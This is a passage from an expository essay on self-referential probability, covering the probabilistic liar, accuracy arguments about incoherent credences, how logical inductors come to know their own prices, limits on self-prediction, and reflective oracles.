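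The only remaining value is 0.5. At 0.5, the agent is certain that its probability for L lies within any given interval around 0.5, however narrow, such as 0.4999 to 0.5001. But every such interval includes numbers just below 0.5, so the agent never becomes certain whether its probability for L is below 0.5. It assigns a probability of 0.5 to that being so, which matches its probability for L. An observer who could read the exact figure would know that L is false, but the agent stays coherent because it doesn't know the exact figure.

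It is harder to show that one function can do this for every sentence at once. Each coherent function P has a list of all the statements of the form "a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b" that are true of it, and a collection of all the coherent functions that assign probability 1 to everything on that list. The principle holds for P if P belongs to its own collection.

Brouwer's theorem guaranteed fixed points for continuous influence functions, but it doesn't apply here because each P leads to a whole set of functions. Shizuo Kakutani proved a version for this case, and later mathematicians extended it to spaces with infinitely many dimensions, which we need because there are infinitely many sentences. The theorem requires that no set be empty and that any mixture of two members of a set also belong to it. The second condition holds because if two functions assign probability 1 to every sentence on a list, so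 does any average of them.

It also requires that if a sequence of functions approaches P, and a member chosen from each one's collection approaches some function Q, then Q belongs to P's collection. This holds because the inequalities are strict. If P gives φ a value strictly between a and b, so do all functions close enough to P. The members of their collections therefore assign probability 1 to the sentence stating that φ's probability lies strictly between a and b, and so does Q. If the inequalities allowed equality, the argument would fail at the ends of the interval.

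For L, the construction fills in the jump in the influence function. A value below 0.5 still leads to 1, and a value above 0.5 still leads to 0. At exactly 0.5, the list puts the agent's probability within every margin of one half but leaves open which side it is on, so L can have any probability from 0 to 1. This range includes 0.5, so the function now has a fixed point there, whereas before it had none.

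The theorem doesn't provide a way to compute such probabilities. A logical inductor, the subject of the next section, can compute prices for such sentences that settle near their thresholds.

The approximation causes other problems. Let G be equivalent to "the probability of G is below 1". If the agent gave G a probability below 1, the principle would make it certain that it had done so, and therefore certain of G. So it must give G exactly 1. It is then certain that its probability for G is below 1, and also certain that this probability is above 0.9, above 0.999 and above every other fraction below 1. The gap between this probability and 1 would have to be smaller than one divided by any ordinary whole number, and ordinary arithmetic has no such quantity. *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* proves more generally that any agent that obeys the principle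 must give probability zero to "standard theories", its term for those in which the whole numbers are only the ordinary ones.

The agent also can't be certain that it obeys the principle. It is certain that its probability for G is below 1. If it were also certain of the principle, it would conclude that it is certain of this bound, and therefore of G. It would then conclude that its probability for G is 1, which contradicts the bound. As in RKf, an agent can have a kind of self-knowledge that it can't consistently assume it has.

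### Sentences without a single probability

L may have no exact probability. Campbell-Moore (2016), in *Self-referential probability*, calls such sentences the Probabilistic Liar. Her earlier paper, *How to Express Self-Referential Probability*, adapts a method that the philosopher Saul Kripke invented for the liar sentence. The method starts with every sentence about truth or probability undecided. It first settles those that depend only on ordinary facts, such as "heads has a probability of one half", then sentences about those sentences, and continues until nothing changes.

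The construction never settles L, so it restricts L's probability only to the range from 0 to 1. Other sentences can have narrower ranges. For example, "The coin landed heads, or L" is true whenever the coin landed heads and undecided otherwise, so its probability is somewhere from one half to 1.

Campbell-Moore can then keep a rule of introspection without inconsistency by stating it with a truth predicate. Roughly, if it is *true* that a sentence has at least a given probability, then it is certain that this is true. The rule does not apply where Kripke's method leaves a claim about probability undecided.

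Asking what Nora would pay for a bet on L may not reveal her probability for L. Suppose she will buy or sell a $1 ticket on L at a price equal to her credence. If the price is 30 cents, L is true, so a bookmaker who knows this buys the ticket from her and she loses 70 cents. If the price is 80 cents, L is false, so he sells her the ticket and she loses 80 cents. She loses least, 50 cents, at a price of 50 cents. Campbell-Moore suggests that an agent in a case like this shouldn't bet with his credences. That is sensible advice, but awkward for anyone who, like Ramsey, measures credences by betting.

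Bowen (2021) argues in *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality* that a rational agent should respond to the Probabilistic Liar by suspending judgement. But if Nora suspends judgement by having no probability for L, she doesn't assign it a probability below one half, so L is false. If she can work that out, she has a reason to give L a probability of 0, which would make it true. Kripke-style theories escape this only because their language can't express that a sentence is undecided. That limitation was one of the complaints that led Christiano and his co-authors to use probabilities.

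### Whether accuracy can require incoherence

Caie argued in 2013 for a more radical conclusion, that if rational credences are the ones that bring a person closest to the truth, she must sometimes break the laws of probability. Suppose Nora has a credence of x in L and y in its negation, and her inaccuracy is the sum of the squared errors. If she is coherent, y is 1 − x. When x is below one half, L is true and her inaccuracy is 2(1 − x)², which is more than 0.5. When x is one half or above, L is false and her inaccuracy is 2x², which is at least 0.5. The lowest inaccuracy she can reach while coherent is therefore 0.5, when her credence in both sentences is one half.

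If she has a credence of 0.5 in L and 1 in its negation, L is false, so her error is 0.25 for L and 0 for its negation. No other pair of credences is as accurate. Her credences add up to 1.5, but her total inaccuracy is half that of the most accurate coherent person, and she can know all this in advance.

The standard accuracy argument for coherence still counts against her credences. Subtracting 0.25 from each of them gives the coherent pair 0.25 and 0.75. This pair is closer to the truth in either case, because if L is false, its error is 0.125 and hers is 0.25, and if L is true, its error is 1.125 and hers is 1.25. But if she adopted it, L would become true and her error would rise to 1.125. The standard argument favors the coherent pair because it measures that pair's error against the facts as they would be if she didn't have it.

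The philosopher James Joyce, who devised that argument, answers Caie by separating the act of adopting credences from the state that results. We might advise Nora to adopt the incoherent pair and still think her irrational once she has it. Konek and Levinstein gave a similar answer to Greaves's cases. Carr, in *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief*, replies that this can't be a complete answer. Her main example works like Bob's leap. A yoga teacher tells a pupil that her chance of managing a handstand will equal her credence that she will manage it. The pupil's credence was one half, and the news gives her no more reason to expect success than failure, so Carr thinks she may reasonably keep that credence. But only a credence of 0 or 1 would make her perfectly accurate.

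If the pupil makes herself certain that she will succeed, her new state is coherent and correct. Her only mistake is moving to it without evidence, which is exactly what a rule of maximising accuracy requires. Joyce can't praise the act and blame the state here, because the act deserves the blame. Carr adds that it would be strange for the same evidence to support certainty of success and certainty of failure but nothing in between. The pupil might also have learned, from experience or from a neuroscientist, that she is someone who stays unsure in such situations.

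Carr therefore accepts Caie's calculation but rejects his premise. In her view, rational belief follows the evidence, even when that doesn't make it as accurate as possible. This blocks the argument for incoherence, but it doesn't give Nora a good credence in L. Carr admits that incoherent credences and unstable ones are both unattractive in such a case. Nora could coherently have a credence of 0.7 in L if she were 70% sure that her credence in L was below one half. But as soon as she noticed that it was 0.7, she would have to reject L.

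The usual defence of coherence also has a problem, because it measures how close the pair 0.25 and 0.75 comes to the truth in a situation where nobody holds it. As Carr says, we can make that comparison for a pair of numbers, but it isn't clear why it should matter to a person who wants to believe the truth. Suppose a theory instead counts only the accuracy of credences people actually adopt. Being right about one's own credences would then add accuracy without any tradeoff, so nobody would be permitted to doubt them, even with good psychological evidence that people misjudge what they believe.

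Caie doesn't think surprising verdicts of this kind refute the theory behind his argument. He later objects, in *A Problem for Credal Consequentialism*, that people often can't conceive of all the credences they might adopt, or of what would follow from adopting them. They then have no expected accuracy to assign to some of their options. In such cases, he argues, the theory has to permit every possible state of belief, forbid every one, or imply that none can be rational or irrational.

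## How logical inductors learn their own probabilities

Classical probability theory does not allow Nora's 10% probability that a distant digit of pi is a 4. If the digit is a 4, arithmetic guarantees it, so the theory requires her to be as sure of it as she is that 1 + 1 = 2.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposes a standard that a reasoner with limited computing time can meet. The standard doesn't mention self-knowledge, but a program that meets it will eventually have accurate beliefs about its own probabilities, even for sentences like L.

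Logical inductors meet a weaker version of an old betting standard, which says that a coherent person never accepts a set of bets that is certain to lose her money. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, note that this is too strict for a limited reasoner, because a bookmaker who knows just one fact of logic that she doesn't can be certain to win. They require instead that no bookmaker with limited computing time can win an unlimited amount while risking only a limited amount.

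### Credences as prices

A logical inductor is a program that assigns a number from 0 to 1 to every sentence of arithmetic each day. The number is the program's credence in the sentence on that day. It is also the price in dollars at which the program will buy or sell a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. We write Pₙ(φ) for the price of the sentence φ on day n.

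Meanwhile, a theorem prover works through possible proofs. By day n, it might have listed every theorem with a proof of at most n characters in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. A sentence may have a price for a very long time before the prover reaches it, so good prices have to be in line with proofs that haven't been found yet.

The bookmakers are programs called traders. Each day a trader produces a strategy, which determines how many shares it buys or sells given that day's prices and all earlier ones. A trader is efficient if the time it needs to produce its strategy for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³.

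Traders can be very simple. One compares the price of each sentence with the price of its double negation, "it is not the case that it is not the case that …". If the sentence costs 40 cents and the double negation costs 50, the trader buys a tenth of a share in the sentence and sells a tenth of a share in the double negation, which earns it a cent whatever the sentence is about.

Strategies must also be continuous, which means that a small enough change in prices changes an order only slightly. In effect, traders can respond to prices only with limited precision. For example, a trader can't buy a whole share at any price below 50 cents and nothing at 50 cents, but it can reduce its order gradually from one share at 49 cents to none at 50 cents.

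Suppose "1 + 1 = 2" costs 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share a day. If the prover proves the sentence on day 20, the trader has risked at most $10 by then, and it gains another 50 cents every day afterward. This trader exploits the market. To define exploitation precisely, Garrabrant and colleagues consider every way of calling sentences true or false that agrees with the theorems proved so far and with the rules for "not", "and" and "or". Each day, they value the trader's holdings under each of these assignments. The trader exploits the market if these values never fall below some fixed amount but rise without limit.

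This definition also counts profits on sentences the prover will never settle. Suppose "φ or ψ" has a proof but neither φ nor ψ does. A trader that buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents has spent $5 on shares that are worth at least $10 once the prover proves "φ or ψ". If the trader could keep buying at those prices, it would exploit the market.

A logical inductor is a market that no efficient trader can exploit, meaning that none can make unlimited profits while risking only limited losses. This definition implies many properties, including that the price of every sentence eventually settles. If a price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents forever, a trader could exploit the market by repeatedly buying low and selling high.

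If there is no efficient way to predict distant digits of pi, the price of "the nth digit of pi is a 4" approaches 10 cents as n grows. Nora's 10% is therefore consistent with a standard of good reasoning that allows for unfinished calculations. Defenders of the view that credences are beliefs about evidential probability needed such a standard to explain Amy's credence about her package.

### How the program finds its prices

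The prices on any day depend on what traders would do at those prices. The program resolves this circularity by finding a fixed point. For a single trader and a single sentence, it takes a possible price, adds the number of shares the trader would buy at that price (or subtracts the number it would sell), and limits the result to between 0 and 1. Suppose the trader's order is half the difference between 0.7 and the price. At a price of 0.5, it buys 0.1 shares, so the adjusted price is 0.6. At 0.7, it buys nothing and the price doesn't change, so 0.7 is a fixed point.

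If a trader buys a share at every price, the only fixed point is $1, where the trader can't profit because the share pays at most $1. At any fixed point, the trader either doesn't trade, buys at $1 or sells at $0, so it can't gain. Because strategies are continuous, the adjustment is too, and Brouwer's theorem guarantees a fixed point for any finite number of sentences at once. The program searches through lists of fractions until it finds prices close enough to the fixed point that the trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n, which limits its total gain over all days to at most $1.

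The program deals with all the efficient traders at once by combining them into one. It lists them, lets the kth start trading on day k, and makes copies of each with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. It reduces a copy's trades when necessary so that the copy can't lose more than its budget, and it scales the trades of trader k's $b copy by 2^−(k+b). Even if every copy lost its whole budget, the combined trader would lose only $2.

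If some efficient trader exploited the market, its copy with a large enough budget would also gain without limit. The other copies could cancel at most $2 of this, so the combined trader would gain without limit too. But the program sets its prices so that the combined trader never gains as much as $1. Therefore, no efficient trader exploits the market.

### Beliefs about today's prices

The program calculates its prices, so sentences about them are sentences of arithmetic and have prices too. Let φₙ be "the nth digit of pi is a 4", and let Sₙ be "on day n, φₙ costs between 5 and 20 cents". On any particular day n, the price of Sₙ may be badly wrong, because the program may not yet have learned how Sₙ relates to its prices. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that it eventually learns this relationship.

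Their introspection theorem applies to any series of sentences φ₁, φ₂, … that an efficient program can list. Let aₙ and bₙ be the ends of an interval, which may change from day to day and may themselves depend continuously on the market's prices. Choose margins δₙ that are positive, shrink towards 0 and are easy to compute. Then there are errors εₙ, also shrinking towards 0, such that on every day n:

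- if aₙ + δₙ < Pₙ(φₙ) < bₙ − δₙ, then Pₙ("aₙ < Pₙ(φₙ) < bₙ") > 1 − εₙ;
- if Pₙ(φₙ) ≤ aₙ − δₙ or Pₙ(φₙ) ≥ bₙ + δₙ, then Pₙ("aₙ < Pₙ(φₙ) < bₙ") < εₙ.

The program is nearly certain that a price is inside the interval if it is inside by more than the margin, and nearly certain that it isn't if it is outside by at least the margin. Suppose the margin is 1 cent on some late day. If φₙ costs 10 cents, Sₙ costs almost $1. If φₙ costs 30 cents, Sₙ costs almost nothing. If φₙ costs 5.5 cents, which is within a cent of the interval's lower end, the theorem doesn't restrict the price of Sₙ.

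Without the margins, sentences like L would make the theorem false. If a sentence is equivalent to "today this sentence costs less than 50 cents", the theorem would require its price to be close to $1 whenever it was below 50 cents and close to 0 otherwise, which is impossible. With margins, the price can stay close to 50 cents, where the theorem requires nothing.

To see why the theorem holds, suppose that φₙ costs 10 cents, so that Sₙ is true, but Sₙ costs only 70 cents. The prover will eventually prove Sₙ by running the calculation that produced the prices for day n. This may happen long after day n, but a trader's strategy can respond to the price of φₙ immediately. The trader buys Sₙ for 70 cents and receives $1 when the proof arrives. If such mistakes went on forever, the trader could make unlimited profits while limiting its risk by waiting for old shares to pay out before buying many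 new ones. If Sₙ were false but expensive, another trader could profit in the same way by selling it.

The trader can't start buying abruptly when φₙ reaches 5 cents, because its strategy must be continuous. Let wₙ be the size of its order. It can be 0 when φₙ costs 5 cents or less, rise steadily to 1 at 6 cents, stay at 1 until 19 cents and fall back to 0 at 20. If we count Sₙ as 1 when it is true and 0 when it is false, then

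wₙ × (1 − Sₙ) = 0,

because wₙ is positive only when the price of φₙ is in the interval, which makes Sₙ true. Garrabrant and colleagues derive their results on introspection from a general theorem that prices come to obey relations of this kind. Here it implies that wₙ × (1 − Pₙ(Sₙ)) approaches 0. When φₙ costs between 6 and 19 cents, wₙ is 1, so the price of Sₙ must approach $1. Nearer the ends of the interval wₙ is small, and the price of Sₙ can be further from $1.

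The program sets the prices of φₙ and Sₙ together, rather than reading the price of φₙ from its memory. Traders would profit if the price of Sₙ kept failing to reflect the price of φₙ. If φₙ had cost 30 cents instead of 10, Sₙ would have cost almost nothing instead of almost $1. The program's belief about its credence therefore varies with the credence, as tracking requires.

A logical inductor can also estimate the price itself. On day 10, it adds the prices of ten claims, which say that the price of φ₁₀ is above 0 cents, above 10 cents, and so on up to above 90 cents, and divides the total by ten. If the price of φ₁₀ is 63 cents and the claims are priced correctly, the seven true claims are priced at $1 and the three false ones at $0, so the estimate is 70 cents. On day 100 it uses a hundred claims, which would give an estimate of 63 cents for the same price. Garrabrant and colleagues prove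 that the difference between the estimate and the actual price approaches 0 over time.

### A sentence that is true if it costs less than 80 cents

For each day n, we can use the diagonal lemma to construct a sentence χₙ that is provably equivalent to "χₙ costs less than 80 cents on day n". As with L, anyone who knows the price can profit by buying below 80 cents and selling at 80 cents or above.

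As n grows, the price of χₙ on day n approaches 80 cents. If it were below 79 cents on infinitely many days, a trader could buy a full share on each of those days and place smaller orders when the price was between 79 and 80 cents. Every share it bought would pay $1, so it would gain without limit. If the price were above 81 cents on infinitely many days, another trader could gain without limit by selling shares that never pay. The same argument works for any margin in place of 1 cent, and for any threshold strictly between $0 and $1 in place of 80 cents.

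The exact price of χₙ on day n may be slightly below 80 cents, which makes χₙ true, or it may not, which makes χₙ false. No efficient trader can predict which will happen well enough to profit indefinitely. Traders would buy χₙ if it reliably looked more than 80% likely to be true, and sell it if it reliably looked less likely. Garrabrant and colleagues also show that the proportion of these sentences true so far keeps returning arbitrarily close to 80%, though it may not stay there.

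This is a form of calibration, but it doesn't give the program an accurate credence in any one of these sentences. The program gives each χₙ a probability of about 80%, whether it is true or false. Alice's strict boss, whose decision also changes abruptly at a threshold, would leave a logical inductor without a stable credence too. Over many such cases, though, an efficient trader could not exploit the inductor's errors.

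The program learns its price for χₙ to within any fixed margin. For example, the price of "on day n, χₙ costs between 79 and 81 cents" approaches $1. But "on day n, χₙ costs less than 80 cents" is equivalent to χₙ, so the program prices it at only about 80 cents. After day n, anyone with enough time can recalculate the price precisely enough to find out whether χₙ was true, and the program's later prices for χₙ approach $0 or $1.

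Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this with a brain scanner. Suppose Nora's friend has a scanner that reads Nora's credences very precisely. He asks her how likely it is that, at exactly 10 a.m. tomorrow, she will give this same claim a probability below 80%. If she becomes confident that she will, her confidence makes the claim false, so she should lower her credence. If she becomes confident that she won't, the claim becomes true, so she should raise it. As 10 a.m. approaches, her credence should swing back and forth until it is so close to 80% that she can't tell what the scanner will show.

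### Trust in later prices

Logical inductors also have beliefs about what their prices will be later, when they have had more time to calculate. Let f(n) be some day after n. For any series of sentences that an efficient program can list, today's price approaches today's estimate of the later price:

Pₙ(φₙ) − Eₙ(P_f(n)(φₙ)) → 0,

where Eₙ is the program's estimate on day n. If it expects a sentence to cost 60 cents on average next month, the sentence should cost about 60 cents today. Van Fraassen's Reflection principle has the same consequence for people.

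The self-trust theorem goes further. Roughly, it says that

Pₙ(φₙ, supposing that P_f(n)(φₙ) > p) is at least about p.

For example, the program may give φₙ a probability of only 20% today. But on the supposition that it will give φₙ a probability above 95% on the later day, it gives φₙ a probability of at least about 95% now. It treats the higher future probability as a sign that it will have found a good reason to believe the sentence.

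The exact theorem replaces the supposition with a weight w, which is 0 if the later price is p or less, rises steadily as the later price goes from p to p + δ, and is 1 above p + δ. By the theorem, the estimate of φₙ × w, counting φₙ as 1 if true and 0 if false, is at least about p times the estimate of w. If the estimate of w isn't close to 0, dividing both sides by it gives the rough version.

Full trust would also apply to exact suppositions, but this would give the wrong result for self-referring sentences. Let φₙ be "on day f(n), φₙ will cost less than 50 cents". If we suppose that φₙ will cost exactly 50 cents, then φₙ is false and its probability should be close to 0, but full trust would require 50%. The weight avoids this because it can't pick out a single exact price. A logical inductor gives φₙ a very low probability on the supposition that it will cost *exactly* 50 cents, but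 about 50% on the supposition that it will cost extremely close to 50 cents.

Garrabrant and colleagues prefer this to full trust because the program can generally rely on its later judgement without copying its later errors about paradoxical sentences. The theorem doesn't address Briggs's cases, in which people expect to reason badly, because the later prices come from the same program with more theorems and more time.

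The theorem also doesn't cover faulty computers. The sentence "φₙ will cost 60 cents on day f(n)" is about what the program would calculate if it ran correctly. If a memory chip failed and the computer displayed 70 cents, the sentence could still be true. To predict what the computer will display, a user needs evidence about the computer as well as the program. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that an inductor could learn about mathematics and the outside world at the same time, for instance through a webcam, but they leave this for later work.

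### Guarantees without a deadline

All these results describe what happens as n grows without limit. The introspection theorem shows that the errors shrink towards 0, but not how quickly. More generally, no program can calculate, for every provable sentence and every margin of error, a day after which the sentence's price will stay within that margin of $1. The price of a sentence without a proof settles below $1, so with such a program we could test whether any sentence has a proof by checking its prices after the calculated days against smaller and smaller margins. Logicians have shown that no program can test this for every sentence of arithmetic.

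The market would also still be a logical inductor if we replaced its first million days of prices with random numbers and kept the later prices the same. Any actual computer runs for a limited time, so a logical inductor running on it could have false beliefs about its own credences the whole time. The standard therefore doesn't determine what credence Nora should have in a particular sentence today, or how well she should know that credence.

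The algorithm is also far too slow to use. Each day it considers more traders and searches through possible lists of prices by brute force. Garrabrant and colleagues call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". They hope it will be useful in the way that Solomonoff induction has been. No computer can carry out that ideal method of prediction, but its approach of combining many predictors and rewarding the accurate ones is common in machine learning. When they wrote, it was an open question whether a small set of fast traders with approximate prices would work well in practice. Users also can't direct the algorithm's effort toward a particular question, such as Goldbach's conjecture or how reliable its own prices are.

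A market that used the final, settled prices from the start would not be a logical inductor. Suppose the language includes infinitely many statements that the axioms leave open, like the results of coin tosses nobody has seen. At least one of the two possible results of the first toss costs 50 cents or less. At least one way to extend that result with a second toss costs 25 cents or less, and the limit halves again with each further toss. Ignoring the continuity requirement, a trader could buy one share at each step and spend at most $1 in total. No theorem will ever rule out that all these results occurred, and if they did, the trader's shares would be worth $1 for every step taken.

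The same plan fails against a logical inductor. The trader would have to choose sentences using prices that a program can calculate, so a program could also list its choices. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if such a list is consistent with the axioms, the settled prices of its sentences all stay above some fixed positive amount, so they can't fall toward zero. No program can calculate all the settled prices, so this protection doesn't extend to a list based on them. The criterion therefore describes a good way of learning, but the beliefs this process leads to would fail the criterion if someone held them from the beginning. This odd result doesn't affect the introspection theorem, which is about the changing prices.

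The theorems also assume that the axioms behind the prover are consistent. A logical inductor for Peano arithmetic never becomes certain of this. For any computable function f, it learns to expect on day n that there is no proof of a contradiction shorter than f(n). But its probability that no such proof exists at all converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1. Its beliefs about its own probabilities can therefore be accurate even though it is never certain of an assumption that the theorems rely on.

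Even so, a logical inductor is a considerable advance on the agent that Christiano and his co-authors described. Its knowledge of its own probabilities is less exact on any given day, but a program can compute it.

The program's knowledge of its credences is also limited to what they are. Garrabrant and colleagues admit that the program's price updates are not very transparent, so a correct belief that φₙ is priced at 10 cents doesn't explain which inferences led to that price. The program gets its accurate belief about today's price by solving for both prices at once, which takes at least as much computation as finding the price of φₙ alone, and the theorems don't provide a way to predict the result with less computation. They also don't specify how an agent should use its prices to choose what to do, though a decision theory described in a later section uses the idea of traders for that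 purpose.

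## Predicting one's own output before producing it

Before working out 17 × 24, a boy can predict that the answer he writes will be near 400, because both numbers are near 20, and that it will end in 8, because 7 × 4 is 28. These predictions hold even if he forgets to carry the 2 and writes 388. To predict the exact figure he will write, including any mistakes, he would need to know much more about how he multiplies.

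An agent faces two obstacles in predicting its own output exactly. First, the prediction may take at least as much work as producing the output. Second, if the agent consults the prediction and then does the opposite, the prediction is wrong, however much computing power went into it.

### The cost of simulating oneself

The most reliable way to predict a program's output is to run a copy of the program, but a program that begins by running a complete copy of itself never finishes. Suppose it finished in T steps, spending at least one step on each of the copy's steps. The copy would also take T steps, and the program would need at least one more to use the result. T would then have to be at least T + 1, which is impossible for a finite number.

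Some programs can predict their output before producing it because there is a shorter way to compute it. A program that adds the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 one at a time could predict its total from the formula n(n + 1)/2, which gives 500,500 after three operations. But no shortcut works for all programs. Suppose a program F could take any program that outputs 0 or 1 and predict its output in a small fraction of the time that program takes to run. We could then write a program G that gives F one minute to predict G's output. G returns the opposite of F's prediction if F answers in time, and 0 otherwise. Since G takes only slightly more than a minute at most, F would answer within the minute and be wrong. The time hierarchy theorem is a precise version of this result.

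In 1950 the philosopher Karl Popper argued that some events would be unpredictable even if physics involved no chance. He imagined a calculating machine that belongs to the world it predicts. To predict itself, the machine needs an up-to-date description of its own state, but producing the description changes that state. He compared the machine to Tristram Shandy, the hero of Laurence Sterne's novel, who writes his life story more slowly than he lives it. Popper concluded that the machine can't predict all of its own future states.

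This argument still allows rough self-descriptions, as does the argument that an agent can't contain a complete model of itself. A laptop makes a rough prediction about itself when it estimates that its battery will last another two hours, and it can ignore the tiny amount of power the estimate uses. MIRI calls these simplified descriptions high-level models, which describe things like tables and chairs instead of atoms. Standard probability theory offers little help in deciding when to switch to a more detailed model or what to do when the rough and detailed models disagree.

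### The contrary agent

More computing power would let an outside observer do the computation a prediction requires, but it wouldn't help anyone predict an agent who reads the prediction and is determined to prove it wrong. In *Does deliberation limit prediction?*, the philosopher Amanda Askell describes a machine that predicts what people will do next with 99% accuracy, as long as they don't see its predictions. If someone tells Bob, a rebellious test subject, that he is at least 50% likely to do something, he doesn't do it, and if they tell him he is less than 50% likely to, he does. The researchers ask the machine what Bob will do if he sees its prediction.

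Bob responds to predictions the way Alice's strict boss responded to her credence, so his influence function has no fixed point. Askell shows that the case relies on three assumptions that can't all be true: that one process predicts every process correctly, that another always does the opposite of what it is predicted to do, and that someone feeds the first process's predictions into the second.

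In the halting problem, we reject the assumption of perfect prediction. No program can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop, because some program could use the answer about itself and do the opposite. With time travel, most people instead reject the assumption that the agent can defy the prediction, and say that someone who goes back to kill his grandfather, then a child, will somehow fail. Rejecting the remaining assumption, that the machine can report its prediction, would be odd, because the machine would then have to break down or print nonsense every time the researchers tried the experiment.

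Bob could also be his own prediction machine, and Askell finds it more plausible in this case that he can't defy the prediction. If he can't help forming an accurate prediction between deciding to act and acting, he will never defy it. But that prediction comes too late to help him decide. The next section discusses whether he can have one while still deciding. In the original case, Askell is willing to accept that we can't always predict people like Bob, even with complete information. She doesn't find this very troubling, because the failures occur only when the prediction affects what it predicts.

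Bob is easy to predict for anyone who doesn't tell him the prediction. If the machine's screen shows 70%, an observer who can see the screen knows that Bob won't do it. The contradiction arises only for a prediction that Bob uses.

In 1960, the British physicist and brain researcher Donald MacKay drew a conclusion about free choice from a similar case. Suppose a scientist calculates from the state of Nora's brain that she will choose tea. The scientist may be right if he tells nobody. But if Nora came to believe him, her brain would no longer be in the state he started from. He could allow for this by looking for a prediction that would be correct if she believed it. She would then be right to believe it, but she wouldn't be mistaken if she didn't, because he calculated it on the assumption that she would. MacKay concluded that even if her brain is deterministic, there is no prediction of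 her choice that she would be both right to believe and mistaken to disbelieve.

The scientist's adjusted prediction is a fixed point, and MacKay is right that its accuracy can depend on Nora accepting it. But if she has drunk tea every morning for thirty years and no forecast would stop her, her influence function is constant, and she would be wrong to reject the prediction.

An agent can predict its own output without contradiction if the process that produces the output doesn't use the prediction. For example, a chess program might store an estimate of how long its next move will take and never read it. An agent can also use a prediction if its response to the prediction keeps the prediction true, as when someone says she will leave at six and then does.

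### An oracle for the machines that consult it

Ordinary self-interest can lead an agent to act against predictions. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins a dollar if the choices match, and the second wins it if they differ. If each could predict the other's choice, whoever was going to lose would switch.

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) considers two programs that play this game with unlimited computing time and full knowledge of each other's code. If each runs the other to see what it will do, both loop forever. The paper quotes the game theorist Ken Binmore, who noted in 1987 that a machine can predict its opponents perfectly, but not while also playing against them.

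Logicians often imagine an oracle, a device that answers questions no program can answer. An oracle for the halting problem can determine whether any ordinary program will stop, but not whether a program that consults the oracle will stop. Determining that requires a stronger oracle, which has the same limitation, and so on without end. Fallenstein and colleagues define a single oracle that answers questions about programs that consult it.

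Let M be a program that can toss coins and consult the oracle, and that always ends by outputting 0 or 1. For any fraction p from 0 to 1, we can ask the oracle whether M outputs 1 with probability above p. The oracle is reflective if it follows these rules for every M and p:

- if M outputs 1 with probability above p, the oracle answers yes;
- if M outputs 1 with probability below p, the oracle answers no;
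- if the probability is exactly p, the oracle may give either answer, and may choose between them at random.

Let C be a program that asks the oracle whether C outputs 1 with probability above one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If C's probability of outputting 1 were above one half, the oracle would always answer yes and C would always output 0. If it were below one half, the oracle would always answer no and C would always output 1. Both cases are contradictory, so the probability must be exactly one half. The oracle can then answer at random, and if it answers yes half the time, C outputs 1 half the time, as required.

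C does the opposite of every answer it gets, so every answer is wrong as a prediction of C's next output. But the oracle's answers are about C's probability of outputting 1, and when this is exactly one half, the rules allow either answer. A version of C that also asked about 49% and 51% would get a definite yes and a definite no. By narrowing the interval further, it could learn its own probability to any precision without learning which output was coming.

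If C asks about 80% instead of one half, the same reasoning shows that it must output 1 exactly 80% of the time, so the oracle says yes 20% of the time. The 80% resembles the logical inductor's price of about 80 cents for its self-referring sentences. However, those sentences were already true or false, while C's output isn't settled until the oracle answers.

If a program does what the oracle predicts, the rules allow more than one result. Suppose D asks the oracle whether D outputs 1 with probability above one half, then outputs 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. The oracle can consistently answer yes every time, no every time, or each half the time, so there are many reflective oracles. As with Heitzig's founder, D's probability of outputting 1 depends on which of the correct answers the oracle gives.

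### Why there is such an oracle

To prove that a reflective oracle exists, Fallenstein and colleagues imagine a table that lists the probability that the oracle answers yes to each question and the probability that each program outputs 1. Each question is about a program and a probability p. We can correct any such table as follows. If the table gives the program a probability above p, the corrected table has the oracle answer yes. If the probability is below p, the oracle answers no, and if it equals p, any probability of yes will do.

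To correct a program's entry, we look at its first step. If the program tosses a fair coin, we can treat each of the two possible continuations as a program with its own entry in the table. The corrected probability is the average of those two entries. If the program consults the oracle, we weight the average by the table's probability of a yes answer. If the program stops, the corrected probability is 1 or 0, depending on what it has output.

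A table that counts as a correction of itself describes a reflective oracle. The extended version of Kakutani's theorem guarantees that such a table exists, as it did for the agent that Christiano and his co-authors described. The theorem requires that any mixture of two permitted corrections also be permitted, so the oracle must be free to randomise when the probability is exactly p. If the oracle always had to give a definite answer in that case, the question about C would have no consistent answer.

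A stricter version of the rules also covers programs that may never stop. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and runs forever with probability 0.2. The oracle then answers as if the probability of outputting 1 were some number from 0.3 to 0.5. This amounts to dividing the remaining 0.2 between the two outputs in any proportion.

### How computable it is

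No ordinary program can calculate the answers of a reflective oracle. If one could, we could write a program that calculates, without asking the oracle, how it would answer the question "Does this program output 1 with probability greater than one half?" The program would then output 0 if the oracle would probably say yes, and 1 otherwise. Because the program uses no randomness, its probability of outputting 1 is either 0 or 1, so the oracle would have to give a definite answer, but the program's output would always make that answer wrong.

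*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) proves that at least one reflective oracle is limit computable. This means a program can produce guesses that eventually come as close as we like to the oracle's answers, though we never know when they have.

Their program lists all possible questions and works in stages. At stage k, it has approximate answers to the first k questions, each a probability of saying yes that is a multiple of 1/2ᵏ. It checks these answers by running the programs the questions are about for k steps and looking for violations of the rules. If the answers pass, it makes them more precise and adds the next question. If no extension passes, it goes back and changes an earlier choice. Each stage has only finitely many options, so the program can go back to any given stage only finitely often, and the answers settle.

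A reflective oracle answers questions about what programs output, but it can't solve the halting problem. It has some freedom in how it answers about programs that never stop, so its answers don't reveal which programs halt. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) also shows that some reflective oracles are not even limit computable, because an oracle could use the same freedom to encode information that no program could approximate.

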